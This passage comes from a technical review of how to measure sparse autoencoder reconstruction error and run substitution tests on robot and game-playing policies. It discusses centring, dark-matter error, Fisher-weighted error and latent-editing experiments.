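For a policy, the activations should come from rollouts, episodes the policy plays itself. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* collected 50 rollouts per task for its robot policies. The next step is to set aside whole episodes for testing, because consecutive camera frames are almost identical, and in the board game a rejected move leaves the board unchanged. If an experimenter instead picks single time steps at random for testing, nearly every test activation has a close copy in the training set, and the score partly measures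 memorisation.

The experimenter then subtracts the mean activation over the training episodes from all activations, including those in the test set, and fits dictionaries of several widths, each at several sparsity settings. A plot of test error against the average number of active latents, with one curve per width, shows whether more directions, more active latents, or neither would reduce the error. A single trained SAE gives only one point on this plot.

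Normalisation can make scores from different studies incomparable. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) subtracts a learned bias from each robot-policy activation, then subtracts the mean of its coordinates and scales the result to length one. Its SAE reconstructs this scaled vector, so an error on a short activation counts as much as an error on a long one.

### Shared offsets and dominant directions

Centring matters because many networks add nearly the same large vector to every activation. Suppose this vector has length 10, and the part of the activation that varies is perpendicular to it and has a mean squared length of 1. The mean squared length of the whole activation is then 101.

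| What the reconstruction contains | Squared error | Error as a share of squared length | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offset alone | 1 | 1.0% | 100% |
| The offset and half the variance | 0.5 | 0.5% | 50% |
| The offset and 90% of the variance | 0.1 | 0.1% | 10% |

An SAE that has learned only a constant looks 99% accurate on the uncentred measure. The three reconstructions in the table also look almost equally good on it, although the first contains no information about the state.

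Ahmed and colleagues ran π0.5 on a physical robot arm and found that an offset shared by all vectors made up 88 to 95% of their length. Squaring these figures gives 77 to 90% of the squared length, so a constant vector would leave only 10 to 23% unexplained on the uncentred measure.

An offset can also make the dictionary fit worse. With an offset $\mu$ and a varying part $y$, an encoder with weights $w_i$ for latent $i$ computes $w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot y$, and the first term is the same for every input. If that term is large, TopK selects the latents that point along the offset every time, and the others never fire. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on biology models. Subtracting the mean reduced the share of dead latents at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3, and from 98%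 to under 5% on AlphaFold3. An SAE can in principle learn the offset through its decoder bias, but the paper argues that training does not correct the problem in time. An offset may also have contributed to the 80% of latents that never fired in DuPlessie's Ms. Pacman dictionary.

Centring removes only what is constant. If one direction varies much more than all the others, it still dominates the variance. If that direction holds 95% of the variance, and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses 40% of the remaining variance, the FVU is only 2%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that reconstructing a single dominant direction also barely constrains the latents, because infinitely many TopK SAEs can do it without error, and the active directions of one can be almost perpendicular to those of another.

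In OpenVLA, two tokens that the policy attends to in every image have far longer vectors than the rest. Ahmed and colleagues sensibly left them out of the fit, so the resulting score does not cover them.

### Error that remains as dictionaries grow

Wider dictionaries usually leave less error. Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs of many widths on language models, found that the error falls as a power law towards a constant:

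$$E(m) \approx A\,m^{-\alpha} + c$$

Doubling the number of latents $m$ removes a fixed share of the error above $c$ but does not reduce $c$. The unexplained part is called "dark matter", by analogy with astronomy. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what it consists of.

They used published SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest. Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the residual. The first regression looks for a vector $a$ such that

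$$a \cdot x \approx \|e\|^2$$

It predicts from the activation how large the error will be. In most layers it explained 70 to 95% of the variation in error size, with lower values in the first and last few layers. The second regression looks for a matrix $B$ that predicts the whole error vector:

$$Bx \approx e$$

A linear map $B$ from the activation $x$ to the SAE error $e$ explained between 15 and 72% of the error, and less for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder, $e - Bx$, the nonlinear error. Another regression used a single scale factor to predict a large SAE's error on each token from a smaller SAE's error on the same token. It also worked well, so larger and smaller dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens.

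Shrinkage alone does not explain the linear error. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but if $B$ only corrected the length, the cosine similarity between $Bx$ and $x$ would be 1. The measured value was about 0.5.

The share of variance that neither the SAE nor the linear map accounts for is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, this quantity stayed roughly constant as the SAEs became wider, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. In the other layers they examined in detail, it fell somewhat with width.

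Engels and colleagues use this constant and the power law to divide the error into three parts. For example, suppose an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, the power law levels off at 22%, and the nonlinear share stays at 15%. The 8 points above the power law's limit come from missing features that a wider dictionary would learn. The 7 points between 22 and 15 are linear error that remains at any width, and the last 15 are nonlinear error. This division depends on both trends continuing beyond the largest SAE anyone has trained, and the nonlinear share is constant only in middle layers.

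Part of the nonlinear error might come from the encoder choosing the wrong latents. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which builds a code for each activation step by step, using no more latents than the original SAE. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear share hardly changed. A better encoder therefore seems to help little, at least with the same dictionary and number of active latents. However, gradient pursuit is greedy and may miss the best code.

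They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma SAE. The SAE for the linear part left about 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left about 59%. Automatically written descriptions of the latents predicted when they fired about 5 percentage points better for the linear part. Both results suggest that the linear part contains more features that the original SAE had not learned, but the differences are modest.

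### Why nonlinear error does not prove nonlinear features

It is tempting to read the nonlinear error as the part of the model that directions cannot describe. Engels and colleagues give a reason for caution. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions $y_i$ with strengths $w_i$, plus a dense remainder, and the SAE learns approximate versions of the $m$ most common features. The residual is then

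$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \ \text{Dense}(x) \ + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced by the SAE}}$$

The last term contains the SAE's mistakes on features it has learned. The encoder has thresholds, so these mistakes are generally a nonlinear function of the activation even if every feature in the model is a direction.

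A dictionary can leave nonlinear error even when a feature is perfectly linear. Suppose the feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a latent has exactly the right direction. The latent stays off when the strength is below 0.2 and reproduces the strength exactly above that. The error then equals the strength below 0.2 and is zero everywhere else. The best linear prediction explains only 28% of the error's variance, and the other 72% is nonlinear error.

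The opposite mistake is also possible. A policy might store heading on a circle in its own plane, perpendicular to everything else in the activation. If the SAE has no latents for heading, its error is the projection of the activation onto that plane. A projection is a linear map, so the whole circle counts as linear error. If the SAE instead covers the circle with 24 evenly spaced directions, one active at a time, the remaining error is tiny, but a linear map predicts only 0.6% of it.

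| Feature in the model | What the SAE does | Share of the error a linear map predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, strength 0 to 1 | Stays off below 0.2 | 28% |
| A circle | Covers it with 24 directions | 0.6% |
| A circle | Misses it entirely | 100% |

The regressions are therefore better evidence of how the dictionary fails than of the shape of the model's features. Engels and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a synthetic test. They used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, because reconstructions are sums of known directions, and passed them through the SAE again. Noise added to these activations appeared mainly in the estimate of the dense part (correlation 0.98), while noise added to the SAE's output appeared mainly in the nonlinear error (correlation 0.90). They therefore suspect that nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces. The method no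 longer gave the expected pattern when they repeated a version of the test with sums of random vectors, so it may rely on particular properties of SAE directions.

The constant $c$ isn't proof either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities and that curvature alone doesn't imply an error that persists at every width. For example, adding directions can make the error on the circle as small as one likes. A persistent error could come from dense structure or from imperfect training, and the power law doesn't distinguish between them.

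Frequency alone doesn't decide which features are absent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses the best possible dictionary for a given sparsity penalty. Such a dictionary can leave a feature in the residual if the feature varies widely while each latent is off, but not if the feature occurs only when a latent is on. In the paper's example, "labrador" never occurs without "dog", so the dictionary has to mix the labrador direction into its dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular. The same could happen with sequences of events in a policy. The board-game agent sees a second rejection only after a first one, so a latent for "at least one rejection" could absorb part of what the network represents about the second.

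### Dictionaries fitted to one domain

One way to reduce the number of missing features is to train the dictionary on a narrower domain. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models using only medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. At every sparsity level tested, these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than the published Gemma SAEs, which were trained on broad text. A linear map also predicted less of their residuals.

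O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the specialised dictionaries learned most of the linear structure in the domain and left a residual that is more purely nonlinear. A simpler explanation follows from the formula for the residual. If a dictionary learns the missing features, the predictable part of the error shrinks, and the SAE's own mistakes make up a larger share of what remains. The comparison also favours the medical SAEs because it uses the kind of text they were trained on.

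O'Neill and colleagues also report a higher $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ for the medical SAEs, which makes the result harder to interpret. This metric is a share of the activation's variance, not of the residual. Taken literally, a higher value means that the medical SAEs leave more nonlinear error in absolute terms, as well as a larger proportion of it in the residual.

This matters for policies because most policy dictionaries are specialised from the start, such as the one Tan and colleagues fitted to a single game. A good dictionary for such an agent should leave a small, mostly nonlinear residual even if the agent represents everything as directions, so finding one would be only weak evidence that the agent uses nonlinear features.

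### Error in robot policies

Ahmed and colleagues report some of the most detailed error measurements on policies. Their policies learned mostly by imitation, so the numbers do not carry over to reinforcement learning, but the difficulties of measuring error probably do. The team fitted ReLU SAEs with four times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and usually chose the sparsity penalty that came closest to fifty active latents per vector.

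In simulation, they measured the error both on situations used for fitting and on new starting arrangements of the objects:

| Policy and site | Active latents | Unexplained, fitting data | Unexplained, new arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 20 | about 50 of 16,384 | 19.5% | 22.3% |
| π0.5, backbone, layer 11 | 66 of 8,192 | 24.6% | 26.3% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 125 of 4,096 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

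π0.5's backbone processes images and words, and its action expert computes the movements. On new arrangements, the error rises by about 7% of its original value in the backbone and about 27% in the action expert, so the dictionary generalizes less well closer to the action. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues fitted the dictionary on every second frame of an episode. Testing on the frames in between would probably have given an error close to 19.5% and hidden most of the increase.

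The rule of fifty active latents failed for π0.5 in simulation. At four of the six sites (three layers each in the backbone and the action expert), the penalty that came closest to fifty active latents left more variance unexplained than the mean vector does (FVU above 1). Ahmed and colleagues therefore set the penalty separately for the backbone and the action expert, which gave the figures in the table.

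This failure does not show that the activations lack a sparse description. With every latent switched off and the decoder bias set to the mean, an SAE has no sparsity penalty and its loss equals the variance. The lowest possible loss can't exceed that, so the best SAE has an FVU of at most 1 on the data used for fitting. If the reported values come from that data, training must have stopped at a poor solution. A large offset makes this more likely, since the biases in these SAEs start at zero.

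For the physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found no penalty that gave a dictionary with about fifty active latents until they subtracted the mean. The backbone dictionaries for two tasks then left only 1.5% and 2.1% of the variance unexplained, with 30 to 39 active latents. Both figures are far below the 24.6% from simulation, but the checkpoints, scenes and penalties all differed, so the gap is weak evidence about the network itself.

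The action expert was harder to reconstruct. It turns noise into a movement plan over ten steps, and the size and direction of its activations change from step to step. Ahmed and colleagues subtracted a separate mean for each step and found 31% of the variance unexplained on one task, with 57 active latents, and 43% on the other, with 45. With one mean for all ten steps, the differences between steps would have counted as variance, and a dictionary could have scored better just by encoding which step it was.

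Even a low reconstruction error at this site could be misleading. At the last step, 57 to 59% of the variance in the action expert's activations is a copy of the action it is about to output. A dictionary could explain more than half the variance by representing only that copy, and nothing about why the policy chose the action.

### States the policy has not visited before

An FVU is an average over states, and the policy determines which states enter it. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, the mean squared error is

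$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\|x(s) - \hat{x}(s)\|^2$$

Training changes how often a policy visits each state. Replacing activations with a dictionary's reconstructions can also do this if it changes the policy's actions. A dictionary may therefore fit activations from the recorded episodes well but fit poorly on the states that matter later.

For example, suppose the error in the board game is 3% of the original variance on ordinary boards and 60% on boards after several rejections. If those boards make up 1% of the recorded moves, the average error is 3.6%. If the experimenter then introduces a new rule that raises their share to 20%, the average error rises to 14.4%, although neither the network nor the dictionary has changed.

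Reinforcement learning changes both the boards the network sees and its weights, so even the same board can produce a different activation later in training. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can save boards from earlier and later in training and run both versions of the network on both sets. Comparing the old network's activations on the old and new boards shows the effect of the boards, and comparing the two networks' activations on the old boards shows the effect of the weights. The same design works for a language model before and after reinforcement learning.

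Experiments on language models show how a dictionary's fit can change on unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* trained a 25-million-parameter model on simple, typo-free children's stories and fitted ReLU SAEs to its activations on the same stories. It then added typos to new stories. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more latents became active at layer 6 over the course of a story.

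They also defined an energy score that combines the reconstruction error with how unusual the active latents are:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the training data, and $p_i$ is the fraction of training examples on which latent $i$ fires. The second term is large when latents that rarely fire become strongly active.

| Text given to the small model | Mean energy score |
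|---|---|
| Stories without typos | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Stories with typos in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

The score almost perfectly separated stories without typos from stories with typos in 80% of words, and it still worked fairly well at 20%. The poetry and Shakespeare samples also had higher reconstruction errors than the stories. But the score is the sum of two quantities, so its rise does not show how much comes from the residual.

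For an SAE with a sparsity penalty, the number of active latents matters as much as the reconstruction error. An unfamiliar activation can switch on more latents, which may keep the FVU steady while making the code longer and harder to interpret. A TopK SAE cannot activate more than k latents, so a poor fit must show up in the residual or in an odd choice of latents.

*At the Edge of Understanding* attributes the extra latents to spurious concepts in the language model. The dictionary could also be causing them, since it was not trained on such activations and may have to approximate a new direction with several it already has. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives some support for this second explanation. SAEs trained on web text met its conditions for an optimal dictionary less well on computer code, where the residual contained patterns that a dictionary fitted to code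 should have captured.

Refitting the dictionary could help distinguish the two explanations in a policy. The experimenter adds unfamiliar states to the dictionary's training data, keeps its width and sparsity the same, and tests it on new episodes of the same kind. If the error and the number of active latents both fall to their usual levels, the old dictionary lacked the right directions. If they stay high, the policy may represent those states in a way that needs more active latents, or the dictionary may have too few latents in total. Training a wider dictionary would reveal the latter.

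## Whether the policy acts the same on reconstructed activations

A wider or refitted dictionary may shrink the residual, but its size does not show whether the policy's behavior depends on what the residual contains. In the substitution test, we check this by running the policy on the reconstruction alone.

### The test and its baselines

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the policy on a recorded state up to the chosen site and store the activation $x$.
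2. Encode and decode $x$ with the dictionary to get $\hat{x}$, and undo any centring or scaling from the fit.
3. Put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at the same layer and positions, and run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged.
4. Compare the outputs of the two runs.
5. Let the altered policy play whole episodes, with a replacement at every step, and compare its return with that of the original.

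Steps 1 to 4 are an open-loop test, in which the altered policy's choices have no consequences. Step 5 is closed-loop, because each action affects what the policy observes next.

The most sensitive comparison of outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities $\pi$ and the altered ones $\hat{\pi}$:

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)}$$

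The KL divergence between the original policy and the altered one, which runs on reconstructed activations, is zero when both give every action the same probability, and large when the altered policy rarely takes an action that the original often takes. A simpler score is the share of states in which both policies have the same top action. If the critic uses the same activations, its value estimate needs a separate comparison, because it may depend on directions that do not affect the choice of action. Some robot policies, such as π0.5, turn random noise into a movement plan and do not output action probabilities. For these, an experimenter can start both runs from the same noise and compare the planned movements.

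One of three baselines for these scores is the untouched policy, run from the same starting states. The starting states matter because in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, the untouched OpenVLA solved 65% of one group of tasks in one batch of episodes and 76% in another.

Any dictionary, however poor, would pass the substitution test perfectly at a site that doesn't affect the policy's actions. π0.5, for example, discards the output of its backbone's last layer, so replacing activations there could not change any action. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a similar case in ACT, a small robot policy trained by imitation, where swapping in activations from another task left the output identical bit for bit. Replacing every activation with the mean activation shows whether the policy depends on a site at all.

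The mean also serves as the zero point of a common summary score. If $R$ is the average return with a given vector at the site, the recovered share is

$$\frac{R(\hat{x}) - R(\mu)}{R(x) - R(\mu)}$$

A high share can be misleading if the policy performs very badly when given the mean activation, because even a poor reconstruction then recovers most of the gap.

The remaining baseline adds a random vector of the same length as the residual to each activation. If the reconstruction does more damage than the random vector, its error falls mostly along directions the policy uses. Grant and colleagues ran a related control on π0.5, though with much larger changes. They replaced activations in the last two layers of the action expert with those from another task, and the arm then followed the other task's movements in 99.6% of cases. With random vectors of the same length, the arm matched the other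 task's movements only at chance level, but success still fell from 95% to 30% on one group of tasks and from 92% to zero on another. A large enough change in almost any direction can ruin a policy, so the random vector must match the residual's length.

### Which errors change the action

Replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ adds the error $e = \hat{x} - x$, which is the residual with its sign reversed. For a small error, the log-probability of action $a$ changes by

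$$\log \pi(a \mid x + e) - \log \pi(a \mid x) \approx e \cdot g_a, \qquad g_a = \nabla_x \log \pi(a \mid x)$$

The gradient $g_a$ points in the direction that raises the log-probability of action $a$ fastest, so an error perpendicular to it has no first-order effect on that log-probability.

Averaging $e \cdot g_a$ over actions gives zero, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Averaging its square gives a useful measure:

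$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,(e \cdot g_a)^2 = e^\top F e, \qquad F = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, g_a g_a^\top$$

For a small reconstruction error $e$, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} e^\top F e$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the action probabilities with respect to the activation. The Fisher-weighted error is the average of $e^\top F e$ over states. It resembles the mean squared residual, but weights each direction by its effect on the action probabilities.

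For example, suppose a policy chooses between bucket 0 and bucket 1 based on an activation $x = (x_1, x_2)$. The logits are $4x_1$ for bucket 0 and 0 for bucket 1, so at $x = (0.1,\ 1)$ the policy chooses bucket 0 with a probability of 60%.

| Error | Length | Probability of bucket 0 | KL divergence | $\tfrac{1}{2} e^\top F e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 31% | 0.177 | 0.173 |
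| (0, −0.3) | 0.3 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

Both errors add the same amount to the FVU, but only the error along the first coordinate changes the top action.

With $n$ possible actions, $F$ has rank at most $n - 1$. At the marker where the board-game agent picks one of four buckets, at most three of the 256 dimensions can therefore matter to first order on any given board. These three can vary from board to board, so a dictionary can't just leave out the other 253.

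An error of the same length in a random direction has an expected weighted error of $\|e\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/d$, where $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $F$. Dividing the measured $e^\top F e$ by this number shows whether the dictionary's error lies more or less than chance in directions that affect the policy's actions. The ratio is 2 for the harmful error in the example and 0 for the harmless one. The approximation is inaccurate for large errors, so it can help explain why a dictionary fails a substitution test but can't replace the test.

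### From single steps to whole episodes

If the altered policy picks the original action in 99% of states, and the errors are independent, about 37% of hundred-step episodes ($0.99^{100}$) contain no changed action. The damage can grow faster than the episode length. If the policy never recovers from its first changed action, an average of 37 steps in a hundred-step episode come at or after that point, compared with 114 in a 200-step episode.

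Errors are rarely independent, however, and the same 99% agreement can correspond to very different episodes:

| Where the changed actions occur | Hundred-step episodes without a change |
|---|---|
| At random, 1% of steps | 37% |
| At one decisive step in every episode | 0% |
| All in one episode out of a hundred | 99% |

A changed action also need not lower the return. The exact relation uses the advantage of each action:

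$$R(\hat{\pi}) - R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_t A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The expectation is over episodes generated with the altered policy, and $A_\pi$ is the advantage under the original policy. Replacing an action with an equally good one does not change the expected return, but a single change in a decisive state can lose the whole return.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* gives clear examples of harmless changes in behavior. In one, amplifying a single latent in π0.5's action expert by 50% made the arm lift a bowl about 6 cm higher, but the arm still succeeded in all 30 trials, so the change would not show up in the success rate alone.

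Rare but decisive states need their own scores. An ideal player of the board game makes 9.5 moves per episode on average, of which 0.5 are rejected, so only about 5% of its moves come right after a rejection. If reconstruction changed all of these moves and no others, the policy would still choose the original move in about 95% of recorded states. But in closed loop, the altered agent might repeat the rejected move indefinitely, because a rejection leaves the board unchanged. An experimenter could score the moves after a rejection separately or, in a game without such obvious turning points, sort states by how much worse the second-best action is than the best.

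### Robot policies running on reconstructions

Two studies from 2026 ran closed-loop substitution tests on robot policies that learned mostly by imitating demonstrations. Both used LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* fitted TopK-type SAEs with about 64 active latents per token and ran ten episodes per task for each layer. The table shows some of its results, averaged over the suites.

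| Policy and layer | Variance unexplained | Success, untouched | Success on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 8.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 0.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 0.2% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 0.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, backbone, layer 11 | 3.7% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 17 | 4.1% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

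π0.5 performs as well on reconstructed activations as on the originals at every layer tested, even though its reconstructions leave far more variance unexplained than those for OpenVLA's later layers. OpenVLA fails completely with a reconstruction error of 0.1%. Measuring the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) therefore can't replace running the policy on the reconstructed activations.

OpenVLA describes each action with seven tokens, each of which selects one of 256 bins. The paper's explanation is that a small error can shift the choice of bin, and that these shifts accumulate over the episode. Failed episodes typically end with the arm almost motionless. The camera image then stays the same, so the policy gets no new observation that could make it move again.

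Grant and colleagues also found that OpenVLA's success fell to zero when reconstructions replaced its activations at any layer except the last. They support the same explanation with OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the same size that outputs continuous movements and works on reconstructions. But OpenVLA-OFT computes eight steps of movement in a single pass, whereas OpenVLA produces its tokens one at a time, feeding each back in, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bins from that of the feedback. Planning several steps at once also gives errors fewer chances to accumulate.

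OpenVLA's low FVU may be misleading. Only 3.1% of the 32,768 latents at layer 16 ever fired, or about 1,000 latents for a 4,096-dimensional activation. So few latents could reconstruct the activations this closely if a few directions held nearly all the variance. The 0.1% of variance missing from the reconstruction might then contain much of what distinguishes one state from another. The Fisher-weighted error would help test this.

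Grant and colleagues compared five policies and two kinds of SAE, one that reconstructs each token separately and one that reconstructs the average over the tokens. The untouched column below averages the success rates they list for the four suites, and it may not cover exactly the same episodes as the other columns.

| Policy | Untouched | SAE on each token | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
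| π0.5 | 90% | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95% | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 95% | 51% | 80% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 84% | 80% | 83% |

For π0.5, the SAE that reconstructs activations averaged over fifty planned actions explained more than 95% of the variance, but the policy failed when it ran on the reconstructions. Averaging loses the difference between approaching an object and gripping it. The high score probably reflects how well the SAE reconstructs the average, which isn't enough for the policy to work.

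SmolVLA's near-perfect result came from an easier test. The experimenters replaced only what the MLP adds to the residual stream and left the rest unchanged, while the other policies ran on a reconstruction of the whole stream. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar difference within OpenVLA. On one suite, the success rate was 83% when only the MLP output at the last layer was replaced and 67% when the whole stream was.

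The 80% figure for OpenVLA-OFT also needs some caution, because elsewhere Grant and colleagues report 99.2% success with an SAE in place. The untouched policy has the same success rate on one of the four suites, so the 99.2% figure may apply only to the easiest setting.

Grant and colleagues also trained SAEs with an extra loss term that affects how codes at adjacent time steps relate. These codes became almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 instead of 0.86. The SAEs still explained at least 97% of the variance on three of the policies, but success fell on every policy tested.

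Other measures in this literature are open-loop and can't replace these tests. *Beyond Task Success* uses seven statistics to sort latents into memorized, reactive and predictive ones, including how well a latent's strength predicts the next actions. All seven can be computed from recorded activations without running the policy on a reconstruction. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether a linear classifier could predict an episode's success from OpenVLA's average sparse code. On one suite, it reached 79% balanced accuracy, compared with 98% from the original activations. The code had lost information about the outcome, but such a classifier can't show whether the policy used that information.

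### Editing latents while keeping the residual

Most experiments that switch latents off or amplify them do not test the reconstruction. The usual edit multiplies the strengths of a chosen set $S$ of latents by $\alpha$ and adds only the resulting change to the original activation:

$$x' = x + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{i \in S} z_i u_i$$

The residual stays in place, so with $\alpha = 1$ the policy acts the same however poor the dictionary is. A strong effect at $\alpha = 0$ shows that the policy is sensitive to those directions, but it might depend just as much on the residual.

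Both robot studies used this kind of edit. In OpenVLA's last layer, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* switched off single latents whose activity changed at moments such as a grasp or release. Success fell by 19 percentage points on average, while switching off random latents had no such effect. In π0.5's backbone, switching off latents one at a time lowered average success by no more than 3 points for any group of latents, but switching off 16 random active latents together at layer 0 cut success on one suite from 98% to 8%. In π0.5's action expert, switching off a single top-ranked latent usually reduced success to zero. Grant and colleagues likewise found that, at most depths of this action expert, the policy lost at least half its success in at least 40% of the latent-task combinations they tested.

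These results don't prove that the dictionary has found the policy's own variables, because changing activations along other directions can have a similar effect. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* weakened one latent in the action expert by 40% and made equally large changes along directions from other methods. Success fell from 99% to 77% for the latent and to 79.5% for a principal component, one of the directions along which activations vary most. The confidence intervals overlap, so the latent had no clear advantage. A direction picked from a random set lowered success to 89%. In OpenVLA, none of the edits had a measurable effect at this strength.

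The same paper provides some of the best evidence on how damage builds up over an episode. The experimenters chose 180 starting states from which the untouched π0.5 succeeded and switched off one latent for different periods:

| What the experimenters switched off | Success |
|---|---|
| A selected latent, last 10 steps | 83.9% |
| The same latent, last 30 steps | 71.1% |
| The same latent, 30 earlier steps | 58.3% |
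| The same latent, whole episode | 16.7% |
| A random latent, last 30 steps | 91.7% |

The "last" steps are those before the untouched policy would have finished. Longer interventions did more damage, as expected if errors accumulate. The comparison between early and late periods is less clear, because the experimenters chose the early period where the latent's total activity was highest. Its stronger effect could therefore come from a larger edit rather than from errors having more time to grow.

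A policy trained by reinforcement learning might cope better with such errors, because its training included states that its own mistakes led to. The same reconstruction error could therefore cause smaller closed-loop losses in such a policy than in these robot studies.

### Dictionaries trained on the output

When behaviour matters most, a dictionary can also learn from the policy's output instead of its activations. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) does this for a six-layer transformer that predicts moves on a 6 × 6 Othello board. The transformer was trained on about 5.7 million games of random moves, without any reward, so it learned the rules but no strategy.

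For each layer, Zhang trained an SAE on the residual stream and a transcoder, which takes the place of the layer's MLP. Each has 8,192 latents. With the transformer's own weights frozen, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_0$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy of the network's prediction of the next move with the dictionary in place, and $L_0$ is the number of active latents. There is no reconstruction term.

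The score is top-$k$ legal-move accuracy. In a position with $k$ legal moves, it is the share of the network's $k$ most probable moves that are legal. The original network scored 99.62%, and with reconstructed activations from each of the twelve dictionaries it scored between 99.3% and 99.6%. By this measure, the substitution hardly affects behaviour. But the score ignores how the network distributes probability among legal moves, which is what matters for a policy trained on reward.

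Zhang argues that the preserved accuracy rules out poor training as the reason why some latents are hard to explain. This doesn't follow, because a dictionary can preserve the output without reconstructing the activation. Suppose a network stores two independent positive quantities $p$ and $q$ on separate coordinates, and its output depends only on their sum. A dictionary with the single direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ replaces $(p, q)$ with

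$$\left(\frac{p+q}{2},\ \frac{p+q}{2}\right)$$

This dictionary preserves the output exactly with one latent instead of two, so the penalty on active latents favours it. But neither $p$ nor $q$ has its own latent, and if they vary equally, the dictionary leaves half the variance unexplained. A critic that depended on the difference between $p$ and $q$ would fail completely on the reconstruction.

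An output loss doesn't penalize a dictionary for losing directions that don't affect the output. A dictionary can also compute some of what the later layers would compute, for instance by representing "this move is legal" directly where the original activation contains only the positions of the pieces. Zhang reports no reconstruction error for the activations, so it is unclear how far this happened. One could check by training a linear probe for the board on the original activations and applying it to the reconstructed ones. Zhang's probes already decode the board from the original network's fifth layer with 98% accuracy.

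Some latents are easy to interpret. Zhang fitted decision trees that use about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game to predict when each latent fires. In the first layer, 58% of the transcoder latents tested had an almost perfect rule (F1 above 0.99), such as "nobody has played on square 27 or 22 yet". In the last layer, 1.8% did. For SAE latents, the share fell from 36% in the first layer to 7% in the last.

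Interventions confirm that some of these latents affect the output as their rules suggest. In one position, Zhang swapped the strengths of two first-layer latents, one for "the current move is 32" and one for "the current move is 18". The probability of a move that would be legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In the fifth layer, switching off nine latents connected with an opponent's piece on square 8 raised the probability of a move that would be legal only without that piece from 0.02% to 7.4%. Switching off an unrelated latent had no effect. However, all six such experiments used the same game. Zhang also ran them with the dictionary in place, so they show how the altered network works, which may differ from how the original does.

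Although the dictionary preserves the output at the last layer, this layer also raises doubts about sparsity. Its SAE has about 256 active latents on average, and its transcoder about 228, but the vectors they output have only 128 dimensions. An ordinary basis could represent any such vector exactly with 128 numbers.

A dictionary trained on the policy's outputs can therefore pass the substitution test simply because the test measures what it was trained to do. A fairer test would use quantities the dictionary was not trained to predict, such as the value estimate, the probabilities of different legal moves, or the return in unfamiliar states. Tan and colleagues trained their dictionary for the board-game agent with a loss that combined reconstruction error with error in predicting the logits. It had to account for the activations as well as the action, which limits shortcuts but does not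 rule them out.

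## Tests for curved and nonlinear structure

The substitution test checks whether a reconstruction preserves the information the policy uses, but it provides little evidence about whether an activation represents a variable along one direction, along a curve, or through a combination of several directions. Probes, edits to the activation, and dictionaries whose units span more than one direction can help distinguish these cases.

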